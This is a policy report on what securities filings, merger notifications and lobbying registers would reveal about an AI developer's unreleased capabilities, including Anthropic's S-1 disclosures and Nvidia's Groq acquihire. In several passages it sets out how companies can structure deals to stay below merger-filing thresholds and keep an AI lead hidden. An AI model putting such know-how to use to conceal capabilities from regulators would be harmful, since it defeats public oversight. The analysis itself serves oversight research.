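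Trading profits would appear in the company's accounts, though perhaps not on a separate line. Accountants often start by treating anything under 5% of profit as too small to matter, although the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on that figure alone. If a developer earned $10 billion a year before tax, a $300 million trading gain would be 3% of its profit, and the company might include it in "other income" with the interest on its cash. A $2 billion gain would be too large to leave there unexplained.

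### When a company may stay silent

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court said that judges should weigh both the probability and the size of an event that may never happen. If a developer worth $100 billion sees a one-in-five chance that its next model will double the company's value, the expected gain is $20 billion, and most investors would want to know about it.

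The developer doesn't have to tell investors something just because they would want to know it. In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found remarkably rich copper and zinc ore. It kept the discovery quiet for months while it bought the surrounding land. A federal appeals court accepted in 1968 that this was a legitimate reason for silence, but held that insiders who had bought the company's shares in the meantime had broken the law. When rumours reached the newspapers in April 1964, the company issued a press release playing them down, then announced a major discovery four days later. A trial judge eventually found the first release misleading.

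By the same reasoning, a developer with an unreleased AI lead could say nothing while it bought chips and power stations, but it couldn't tell investors that its internal models were no better than its products.

The Supreme Court confirmed the distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Investors had sued a company for failing to discuss a shipping rule that threatened its fuel-storage business. The Court held unanimously that leaving out required information counts as fraud under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements only if the omission makes something else the company said misleading. It compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. The SEC can still penalise a company for leaving required information out of a report. When a company sells shares through a registration statement, buyers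 can also sue over an omitted fact that the rules required, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

Nasdaq's rules require listed companies to publish material news promptly. But a company may delay while it can keep the news confidential, and investors generally can't sue to enforce the rules.

Companies listed in the EU or the UK do have a general duty to publish inside information about themselves as soon as possible, unless publication would harm their legitimate interests and they can keep the information secret in the meantime. European regulators cite an invention that the company has yet to protect as one good reason to wait, so a developer listed in Frankfurt could probably keep a breakthrough secret for a time. It would have to notify the regulator of the delay once it published. Since June 2026 the EU, but not the UK, has also excused companies from publishing the intermediate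 steps of a long process, which may cover much of a model's development.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. For nearly five months, the SEC's staff had access to a draft that investors could not read.

Outsiders learned some things about Anthropic from other companies' reports. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* pointed out that a filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, had disclosed a contract, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, for Anthropic to use xAI's computers. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon's July quarterly report showed a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its Anthropic stock.

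Anthropic's filings disclosed much more. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, and that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put the company's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had $131 billion on hand. In his reading, the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds its own successors. Anyone could see from this that Anthropic expected AI to speed up its research and had enough money to buy very large stakes in other companies.

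The most revealing passage was a paragraph that Anthropic changed twice. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research, which the company meets if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
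|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only the company's website could have missed it, so in this case securities law probably did make a fact about internal AI research public. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and its November 2 version had included a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Leaving that statement in place after November 10 could have misled buyers.

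The disclosure also depended on Anthropic having published a policy that set a threshold. A developer making the same progress without such a policy would have had no threshold to report and could have described its research in more general terms.

*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November 2 version, adds that Anthropic promised not to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight. It also cites sceptics who say that a prospectus is partly an advertisement and that claiming to be close to self-improving AI might attract buyers. That gives Anthropic an incentive to disclose, whereas a developer that wanted to trade on its lead would have an incentive to conceal it.

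### The evidence behind one sentence

Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Shareholders have little power to make it say more, because a company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. However, an independent trust chooses most of the directors.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw more than investors did. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. A court would probably accept that reason as readily as one accepted Texas Gulf's wish to buy land cheaply.

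The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was less precise than the private one. It said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that its researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking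 they had not.

Even a reader who knew that the pace of AI progress had doubled might underestimate how much faster the company's algorithms were improving. AI capability grows through both better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra is a colleague of the METR researchers but did not see the unredacted report.

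Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling that rate through labour alone would take four times as much labour, and tripling it would take nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI may now be giving Anthropic's researchers about a tenfold boost. She calls this very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly twelvefold boost that staff reported informally. An investor would need both the threshold's definition and a model like Cotra's to derive that estimate from Anthropic's paragraph.

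### What the developers publish by choice

Anthropic had published figures on AI-assisted research before its prospectus became public. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Fortune (2026) highlighted another of the company's figures, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

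OpenAI has published comparable material as a private company. In September it reported that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it put the share at 46% in October, double the share in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

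OpenAI's figures are more useful to outsiders for seeing where AI still fails, while Anthropic's better show how much of the work it has taken over. Nobody could use the two sets to work out which company was ahead, because they measure different things. Neither developer has a duty to keep publishing, so either could stop if it decided that its next figures would reveal too much. Giving investors false figures, however, would risk a fraud case.

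### Private developers and AI units in larger groups

A private company that sells shares to selected investors normally files a short notice, Form D, which lists the amount raised and the company's directors and executives but doesn't have to include accounts. Investors can negotiate for more information, but they usually have to keep it secret. Fraud law applies to these sales too, so a private developer that lied to its investors about its models could face an SEC case.

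A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can stay private, because size alone doesn't force a company to start reporting. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the main limit from 500 registered shareholders to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. The count excludes employees who receive shares as pay, and a fund with hundreds of investors can count as one shareholder. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, complained that the SEC was making it even easier to stay private by letting private companies raise money from ordinary savers, and named OpenAI as a beneficiary.

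Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) discussed Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX as possible trillion-dollar listings that year. SpaceX and Anthropic have since listed. Meta and Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, are also listed. OpenAI and China's DeepSeek are the main AI developers that are still private.

A laboratory inside a listed group may disclose less than Anthropic does. Accounting rules require a group to report separate results for a business unit, called a segment, if the group's top executive reviews the unit's results separately and the unit is big enough, which usually means at least 10% of the group's revenue, profit or assets. In a group with $100 billion of profit, a unit that made $5 billion by trading would fall below the profit threshold. Alphabet has reported the cost of developing its general AI models in a group-level total that includes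 other shared costs, so investors couldn't tell how much it spent on the models. They would have more trouble spotting a sudden change at Alphabet's laboratory from its accounts than one at Anthropic from Anthropic's.

### Reporting twice a year

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting listed companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, Form 10-S (SEC, 2026). It would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly report (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). Companies would still have 40 or 45 days to file and still report important events on Form 8-K (Particle, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). The EU and the UK already require only half-yearly reports.

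If a large developer began using its AI in a new way on January 1, its first quarterly report after that would be due by May 10, 129 days later. A half-yearly report would be due by August 9, 220 days after the new use began.

Investor groups including the CFA Institute objected that half-yearly filing would widen information gaps (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). The change was still a proposal on November 24. *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms.

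### Why the SEC mostly catches exaggeration

The SEC's enforcement chief said in autumn 2026 that its lawyers were looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly (Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*). That could include a company that hides what its AI can do, but the SEC's past cases concern companies that claimed too much. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counted 23 AI-related actions that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Most involved promotional schemes or share offerings that never took place. Only three were against listed companies, all of them small.

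Officials can investigate an exaggeration more easily than an understatement because the company has made a claim they can check. If it says it has an AI trading system, they can ask to see it. A company that understates its AI may only have written less, and officials would need to know about the system already to notice that anything was missing.

Exaggeration also produces angry investors, who lose money when the truth comes out. Understatement harms shareholders who sell for too little. They can sue if the company misled them, as shareholders did in *Basic*, where they had sold after the company falsely denied merger talks. But they found out because the merger went ahead. Shareholders who sold while a developer was hiding its best system might never learn that they had a claim.

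The SEC's cases against companies that exaggerated their AI may even encourage understatement. A lawyer who has followed those cases will probably advise a client to describe its AI modestly, and a developer that wants to hide how capable its AI is would gladly take that advice.

Searching filings for mentions of AI would not help much either. Bloomberg Government found that 444 companies in the S&P 500 used AI-related terms in their 2024 annual reports, up from 55 in 2019, and that most of the discussion had moved into the section on risks. Such a search would return both a bank worried about its chatbot and a developer worried about self-improving AI.

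### Nvidia's late report

Even an honestly written prospectus depends on what managers tell the people who prepare it. On December 4, 2026, the chip maker Nvidia gave notice that its quarterly report would be late and acknowledged material weaknesses in its internal controls (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). Internal controls are checks such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. A weakness is material if there is a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will get past the controls.

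Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that investors can no longer rely on the opinion that the auditor, PwC, gave on Nvidia's internal controls. Nvidia acknowledged that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone". Reporting deadlines helped here, because a company that misses one must promptly explain why. But even at Nvidia, one of the most closely watched companies in the world, investors had been relying on an audit opinion that no longer holds.

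Information about AI research is checked less than the accounts are. Listed companies must have procedures for passing reportable facts up to the executives who certify their filings, but auditors don't test whether researchers have told the lawyers about a new model. If only the chief executive and a few researchers knew about the model, the lawyers drafting the annual report wouldn't know what to ask. A newly listed company such as Anthropic also doesn't have to include a formal assessment of its financial controls until its second annual report.

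The executives may not know either. Anthropic warned investors that, as Claude speeds up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", and admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. Its safety policy includes a plan to record critical AI development and to use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Those records would stay inside the company, but the SEC could subpoena them if it had a reason to investigate.

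## Which deals reach the merger agencies, and which are structured to stay out

A developer that buys another company may have to notify the government and wait before closing, whether or not either company is listed. Officials therefore learn of the deal before it takes effect, whereas holdings reports and annual reports rarely give them advance notice. But the duty covers purchases of shares, assets and controlling interests in unincorporated firms, and several AI companies have obtained other firms' staff and technology without buying any of these.

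### The test for a filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) determines which deals companies must report to the merger agencies, using dollar thresholds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) updates every year. *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (Ciani-Dausch, Schwartz and Belin, 2026) lists the figures that took effect on February 17, 2026. If the buyer will hold $133.9 million or less of the target's shares or assets after the deal, neither side has to file. Above $535.5 million, both must file unless an exemption applies. Between those amounts, the companies must also be large enough, which usually means that one has annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million.

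Deals for young software firms in this middle band often need no filing, because a target that manufactures nothing generally counts as large enough only if it has at least $26.8 million of assets or $267.8 million of sales. Suppose a developer pays $500 million for a two-year-old AI firm with $20 million in the bank, few other assets and $30 million of annual sales. The deal needs no filing, because the buyer is mostly paying for code and researchers' skills, which the firm's own balance sheet usually leaves out.

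The test adds up everything a buyer holds in one company, so buying shares in small lots doesn't avoid it, but it doesn't combine purchases of unrelated companies. A developer could buy 20 start-ups for $130 million each, spending $2.6 billion in total, without filing anything. A single purchase at that price would require a filing, an $875,000 fee and a waiting period. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that companies may price a deal just below the threshold even if only to avoid a filing.

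When a filing is due, both companies send their forms to the FTC and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before closing. Officials can issue a second request for more documents, and the companies then can't close until they have supplied them and then, usually, waited another 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), FTC analysis suggests that only about 15–20% of American deals are large enough to report.

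Some large purchases are exempt from filing. An investor may acquire up to 10% of a company's voting shares without filing if it acts "solely for the purpose of investment", which means it doesn't intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. A developer that paid $490 million for 4.9% of a chip supplier could use this exemption only if it had no intention of taking part in the supplier's decisions. Non-voting shares need no filing, and securities that convert into voting shares need none until the holder converts them. Other exemptions cover ordinary purchases of goods, foreign companies with little American business and many purchases of real estate, which could include land for a data centre. Paul Weiss (2026), another law firm, warns clients that the agencies may narrow or abolish several long-standing exemptions.

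Lawyers can also design a buyer that fails the size test. In an example from HSF Kramer, two companies each own 49% of a new firm and an outsider owns the other 2%. Nobody controls the new firm and it has no balance sheet yet, so it fails the test and can buy a target in the middle band without filing. This is legal as long as the two companies have no plan to take over the outsider's 2%.

### The old form returns

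The form now in force has stayed essentially the same for nearly 50 years. Each company must report who owns it, what it owns and how much revenue it earns in each industry. The companies must also attach their agreement and any studies that directors or senior officers used to assess the deal's effect on competition and markets. The FTC estimated that a filing took 37 hours to prepare.

A longer version took effect on February 10, 2025, and raised the FTC's estimate to 68 hours. Companies had to describe where they competed, what they supplied to each other or to each other's rivals, and who could influence the combined company. They also had to report products in development that earned no revenue yet. The longer form would have been more useful for spotting an AI developer's plans, although it did not require companies to report AI capability as such.

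Business groups sued, and on February 12, 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck the new form down. The form would have cost companies about $139.3 million across a year's 3,514 filings, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Merger Filing Update*, and the judge ruled that the FTC hadn't shown that the benefits outweighed this cost. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FTC had not identified one illegal merger in 46 years that the longer form would have stopped. Such evidence is hard to produce because officials can't list mergers whose harm they never recognised. The agencies have since asked the public for examples.

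On March 19 an appeals court refused to keep the 2025 form in force during the FTC's appeal, so the old form returned at once. Companies may still use the 2025 form (Albertson, Ensign and Mommers, *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay*, 2026). The court then put the appeal on hold through December 31 (MLex, *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win*, 2026). The FTC had told the court that it was considering a revised rule and aimed to publish any proposal by the end of the year (Squire Patton Boggs, *HSR Update*, 2026). It does not appear to have published one by early December.

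### What happens below the threshold

In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list the acquisitions they had made from 2010 through 2019 without an HSR filing. Its study, *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms* (2021), counted 616 deals worth at least $1 million, or about one a month for each company. The count left out patent purchases and deals that mainly hired another firm's staff. Around 65% of the deals cost between $1 million and $25 million, but 94 were above the size threshold of the time and went unreported for some other reason, such as an exemption. Nine more would have crossed the threshold if delayed payments to founders and key employees had counted toward the deal's size.

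The study shows how little officials knew about these purchases. The FTC needed compulsory orders and 19 months to describe them, even though some were a decade old. The study did not establish that any of them harmed competition.

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann examined whether companies behave differently when they don't have to report a merger. A change in the law that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million, and Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Filings fell by about 70%. Investigations of the newly exempt deals dropped almost to zero, even though officials could still legally challenge them, and mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group compared with the larger deals.

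The technology crash happened at about the same time, but it could explain the result only if it had encouraged small competitors in particular to merge. More likely, companies noticed nobody was checking. Wollmann's evidence also counts against the hope that officials will learn of unreported deals from newspapers or rivals. In principle, officials could have done so after 2001, but they hardly ever investigated.

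### How Nvidia got Groq's engineers without buying Groq

Groq designed chips for inference, which means running a finished AI model to produce answers. Nvidia already dominated the market for chips that train models. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president and much of its engineering team. Nvidia filed nothing under HSR, and the license and the hiring each help to explain why.

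The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could keep using the technology and license it to others. HSF Kramer explains that the FTC office in charge of filings has long held that such a licence isn't an asset under the HSR rules, whatever it costs. An exclusive licence can be an asset. Hiring people isn't an acquisition, even if they include the founder and the core engineers.

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays shareholders for their shares. Here Nvidia paid for a licence, and the money could reach Groq's investors while they kept their shares. Axios reported at the time that the investors would receive payments based on a $20 billion valuation, and that about 90% of Groq's staff would move to Nvidia. Groq still exists and runs a cloud service on its own chips, so Nvidia can say that nobody bought the company.

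Nvidia's accounts, however, suggest that it acquired a business. Press reports put the price at $20 billion, but The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) found $17 billion in the annual report, of which Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed the rest within a year. Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion as technology and $14.4 billion, about 85% of the price, as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a price that accountants can't assign to any particular asset, and American accounting rules allow it only when a company has acquired a business.

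The accounting rules and HSR define an acquisition for different purposes, so the accounts don't prove that Nvidia should have filed. But investors learned much more from the accounts than from Nvidia's summary of its results, in which Nvidia described the deal only as a "non-exclusive licensing agreement". A private developer could have made the same deal without publishing either document.

Other AI companies had already used similar structures, which lawyers often call reverse acquihires. Most of the deal terms below come from a letter that three senators sent to the antitrust agencies in February 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

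| Deal | Reported payment | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Access to Inflection's models, and most of its staff |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Undisclosed | A licence, and Adept's co-founders |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | A licence, and the co-founders |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion | A 49% stake, and the chief executive |
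| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | A non-exclusive licence, two co-founders and members of the research team |

The senators called the more recent deals "de facto mergers", and what happened to Scale AI supports that description. Within weeks of Meta's investment, Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, left because it regarded the firm as part of Meta. Cognition, an AI company, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf within days.

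The FTC opened an investigation into the Inflection deal and made informal inquiries about Adept, while the Justice Department looked into Character.AI. Neither agency appears to have sued over any of these deals.

Officials and reporters could at least see that well-known founders had changed employers. A developer with a large unreleased AI lead might not need the founders. If its system could already do most of the engineers' work, the developer might want only the smaller firm's data or designs. It could get those through an ordinary licence without hiring anyone, and the agreement would look like thousands of other technology contracts.

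### The rule against avoidance

Under FTC rule 801.90, officials disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid a filing, and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer describes enforcement of this rule as sporadic.

The early cases involved investors who, in the 1980s, had an investment bank buy part of a target's shares for them, with an agreement to transfer the shares later. This kept the investor's own holding below the threshold, then $15 million, and the target didn't learn that someone was building a stake. Donald Trump was one of these investors, and agreed in 1988 to pay $750,000.

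In 2016 Toshiba had to sell its medical-equipment business before its financial year ended on March 31, which left no time for a merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single non-voting share, and a company created for the deal held the voting shares until the review was over. The government argued that Canon had really owned the business since March, because only Canon stood to gain or lose from its performance. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million in 2019. The FTC raised a similar objection in November 2025, when the drug company Novo Nordisk proposed to pay $6 billion for the obesity-drug developer Metsera before filing for merger review. Pfizer bought Metsera instead.

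HSF Kramer argues that acquihires differ from Canon's deal because they have no delayed second step. Canon eventually received the voting shares, but Nvidia has no agreement to take over Groq later, and nobody bought shares on its behalf. HSF Kramer compares the parties to taxpayers, who may arrange their affairs to pay as little as the law requires, and thinks a deal with real economic consequences shouldn't break the rule without some sign of subterfuge.

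The FTC's staff proposed a stricter test after the Canon case. They would ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying a filing. The answer would be yes if Nvidia chose a licence so that Groq's engineers could start work in January instead of after a long review. If Nvidia chose it to avoid taking on Groq's cloud business or debts, the answer would be no, because a licence would have made sense even without a filing rule. Nvidia's internal emails might show why it chose a licence, and the Justice Department can demand them.

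Even a damaging email might not be enough, because officials would still have to show that the deal was in substance an acquisition. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects this to be difficult because a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control of a company. The senators reply that the licence is worth much less to anyone else now that the engineers who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia. HSF Kramer accepts that a licence could be exclusive in practice if the firm that granted it then dissolved. Groq has not dissolved, so the precedents favour Nvidia, but they are settlements over quite different structures.

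Officials have become steadily more critical of acquihires. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether AI acquihires required a filing and whether some unreported ones broke the avoidance rule (WilmerHale, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, 2026). By March the FTC's top antitrust official thought such deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). In June Ferguson told MLex (2026) that acquihires had been "always very small" in the past, often involving only a handful of engineers, and that the FTC was studying whether its current tools were enough.

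Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which relied on the New York Times, reported in September that the Justice Department had been investigating the Groq deal since shortly after its announcement. The department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. According to the Times, it could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

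A fine would hardly deter a company of Nvidia's size. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $19.4 million for a full year, which is roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid for the licence and the staff.

When officials review a deal before it closes, they can ask a court to stop it while the two companies are still separate. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy all of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for $12.9 billion, and expects to close in the first half of 2027. By late October the Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Officials noticed the Groq deal just as quickly, but by then Ross and the other engineers were leaving for Nvidia.

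The two agencies may close part of this gap. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), they asked whether the rules should cover acquihires and some non-exclusive licences, and said that some unreported deals had left firms "intact but not competitively viable". A group of state attorneys general wants companies to disclose more about acquihires in their filings (Haynes Boone's *HSR Update*). But Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment* (2026) notes that the agencies would have to define these deals without forcing companies to report many routine licences and job offers. A minimum price might help, although a developer could then stay below it by splitting the payment between licence fees and salaries.

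### Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

Large cloud companies have gained influence over AI developers by investing money that the developers then spend largely on the investor's computers. In January 2024 the FTC ordered three cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon and Google) and two developers (OpenAI and Anthropic) to hand over information about these partnerships. Its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later. By then the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers.

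The staff found that the investors received different combinations of equity, shares of future revenue, consultation rights, and access to models and to sensitive technical and business information. In return, the developers got computing power that few other firms could supply. The staff warned that such partnerships could strengthen the biggest technology companies, make it expensive for developers to change suppliers, and leave other start-ups short of computing power and skilled workers. They did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

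HSR covers this kind of arrangement poorly. Amazon's investment in Anthropic, for example, was made through notes convertible into shares, and a contract to rent computers is ordinary business. In their 2026 request, the agencies complain that by the time an investor converts such securities and files, the deal they review may have already removed a competitor. The staff report filled in some of the missing facts, but it came more than five years after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019.

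A cloud company may learn of an unreleased model long before any official does. It can see how much computing power the developer uses, and its contract may entitle it to see test results. But it profits if the developer succeeds, so it has little reason to alert anyone.

### The same deals in Europe

The European Union's main merger test usually requires at least two of the companies to each sell more than €250 million a year in the EU, which excludes most start-ups. The European Commission cares less about a deal's legal form. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft's agreement with Inflection was a merger, because Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position.

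Inflection's sales were far too small to trigger an automatic review, but seven EU countries asked the Commission to examine the deal. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that countries can't refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. The seven withdrew their requests and the Commission dropped the matter. Some countries do have that power, and Italy used it to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software firm, which the Commission approved that December.

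The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the largest online platforms, which the Commission designates as gatekeepers, to report planned mergers involving digital services, whatever their size, before they close. The gatekeeper must describe the target's business, the price and the reasons for the deal, and the Commission publishes a list of these mergers every year. Through 2025 the designated companies included Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but not Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic. On the Commission's view of Inflection, a gatekeeper ought to report an acquihire as well, but the company is the first to decide whether its own deal is a merger.

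British law doesn't generally require companies to report mergers, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a deal for about four months after it becomes public. The CMA's powers cover deals for part of a business, and in September 2024 it decided that Inflection's team and know-how counted as one. It could therefore review the kind of deal that American companies don't report. It approved the Inflection deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

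The CMA had more trouble with partnerships. In March 2025, after 15 months, it decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it.

Since 2025 the UK has also required companies it designates as dominant in a digital market, starting with Google and Apple, to report some purchases before closing. They must report when their stake in a company with British business reaches 15%, 25% or 50%, if they pay at least £25 million. This rule would cover many deals far below the American threshold. But it applies only to shares and votes, so a designated company that licensed another company's technology and offered its staff jobs instead would have nothing to report, and the CMA would have to find the deal on its own.

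### What a complete filing would say about an unreleased model

Suppose an AI developer pays $3 billion for a turbine manufacturer because its internal system has shown that the developer will soon need far more electricity than its rivals expect. It files the American merger form promptly and answers every question honestly. The form shows that the developer earns its revenue from software and the target from turbines, and the two don't compete. The internal model doesn't appear on the form because it has no revenue to report.

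The 2025 form would have revealed somewhat more. If the manufacturer also sold turbines to other AI developers, the companies would probably have had to describe those sales, and officials might have asked whether the buyer planned to cut off its rivals' supply. The questions about products in development would have been less useful because they covered only products that might compete with the other company's. A developer buying a maker of coding tools would have had to describe a coding model it intended to sell, but it could reasonably have argued that one it intended to keep for itself was not a product.

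The attached documents are more likely to mention the model. The developer would have to submit with the form, for example, a memo to its directors that said its next system could do the work of the target's 400 engineers and discussed what this would mean for the market. It would probably also have to submit an analysis that an AI system wrote for the chief executive. But a founder who made the decision after an unrecorded conversation would have no document to attach.

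The agencies have considered asking about AI, though for a different purpose. In their March request, they asked what it would cost companies to disclose whether they had used AI to prepare their filings. NetChoice (2026), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed adding questions about AI to the standard form. It argued that officials who need such information should ask for it case by case, for instance through a second request.

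A second request could cover a developer's research plans and internal test results, but officials would first need a reason to send one. The Texas judge noted that 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation or further questions. The Justice Department asked about Hugging Face's importance to Nvidia's competitors, and an official suspicious of the turbine manufacturer deal would probably ask a similar question about turbine supplies to rival developers. A promise to keep supplying those rivals might be enough to win approval.

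## What lobbying and foreign-agent registers show

A developer that fears a merger review, or wants faster permits for a power station, can try to persuade officials or get Congress to change the law. If it employs people to do this regularly, it must register as a lobbying organisation. Its reports show which bills and subjects its lobbyists worked on and which parts of the government they contacted, but not which officials they met or what they asked for. The separate register for people who work for foreign interests is much more detailed.

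### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid attempts to influence Congress and senior federal officials. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A contact is any spoken, written or electronic message to a covered official about matters such as legislation, regulations or federal contracts. Research and planning for those contacts count toward the 20%.

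The same person must meet both tests. In one example from the guidance, a lawyer spends 15% of her time for a client on lobbying and contacts officials, while her colleague spends 25% but contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays.

Spending matters only if somebody passes both tests. A company with its own lobbyist must then register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These thresholds will apply until 2029, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025). Almost any serious lobbying operation would exceed them.

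Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, political appointees and the highest military ranks. Senior career civil servants are mostly not covered. A developer's staff could therefore have weekly meetings with the career official who handles a permit without making a lobbying contact.

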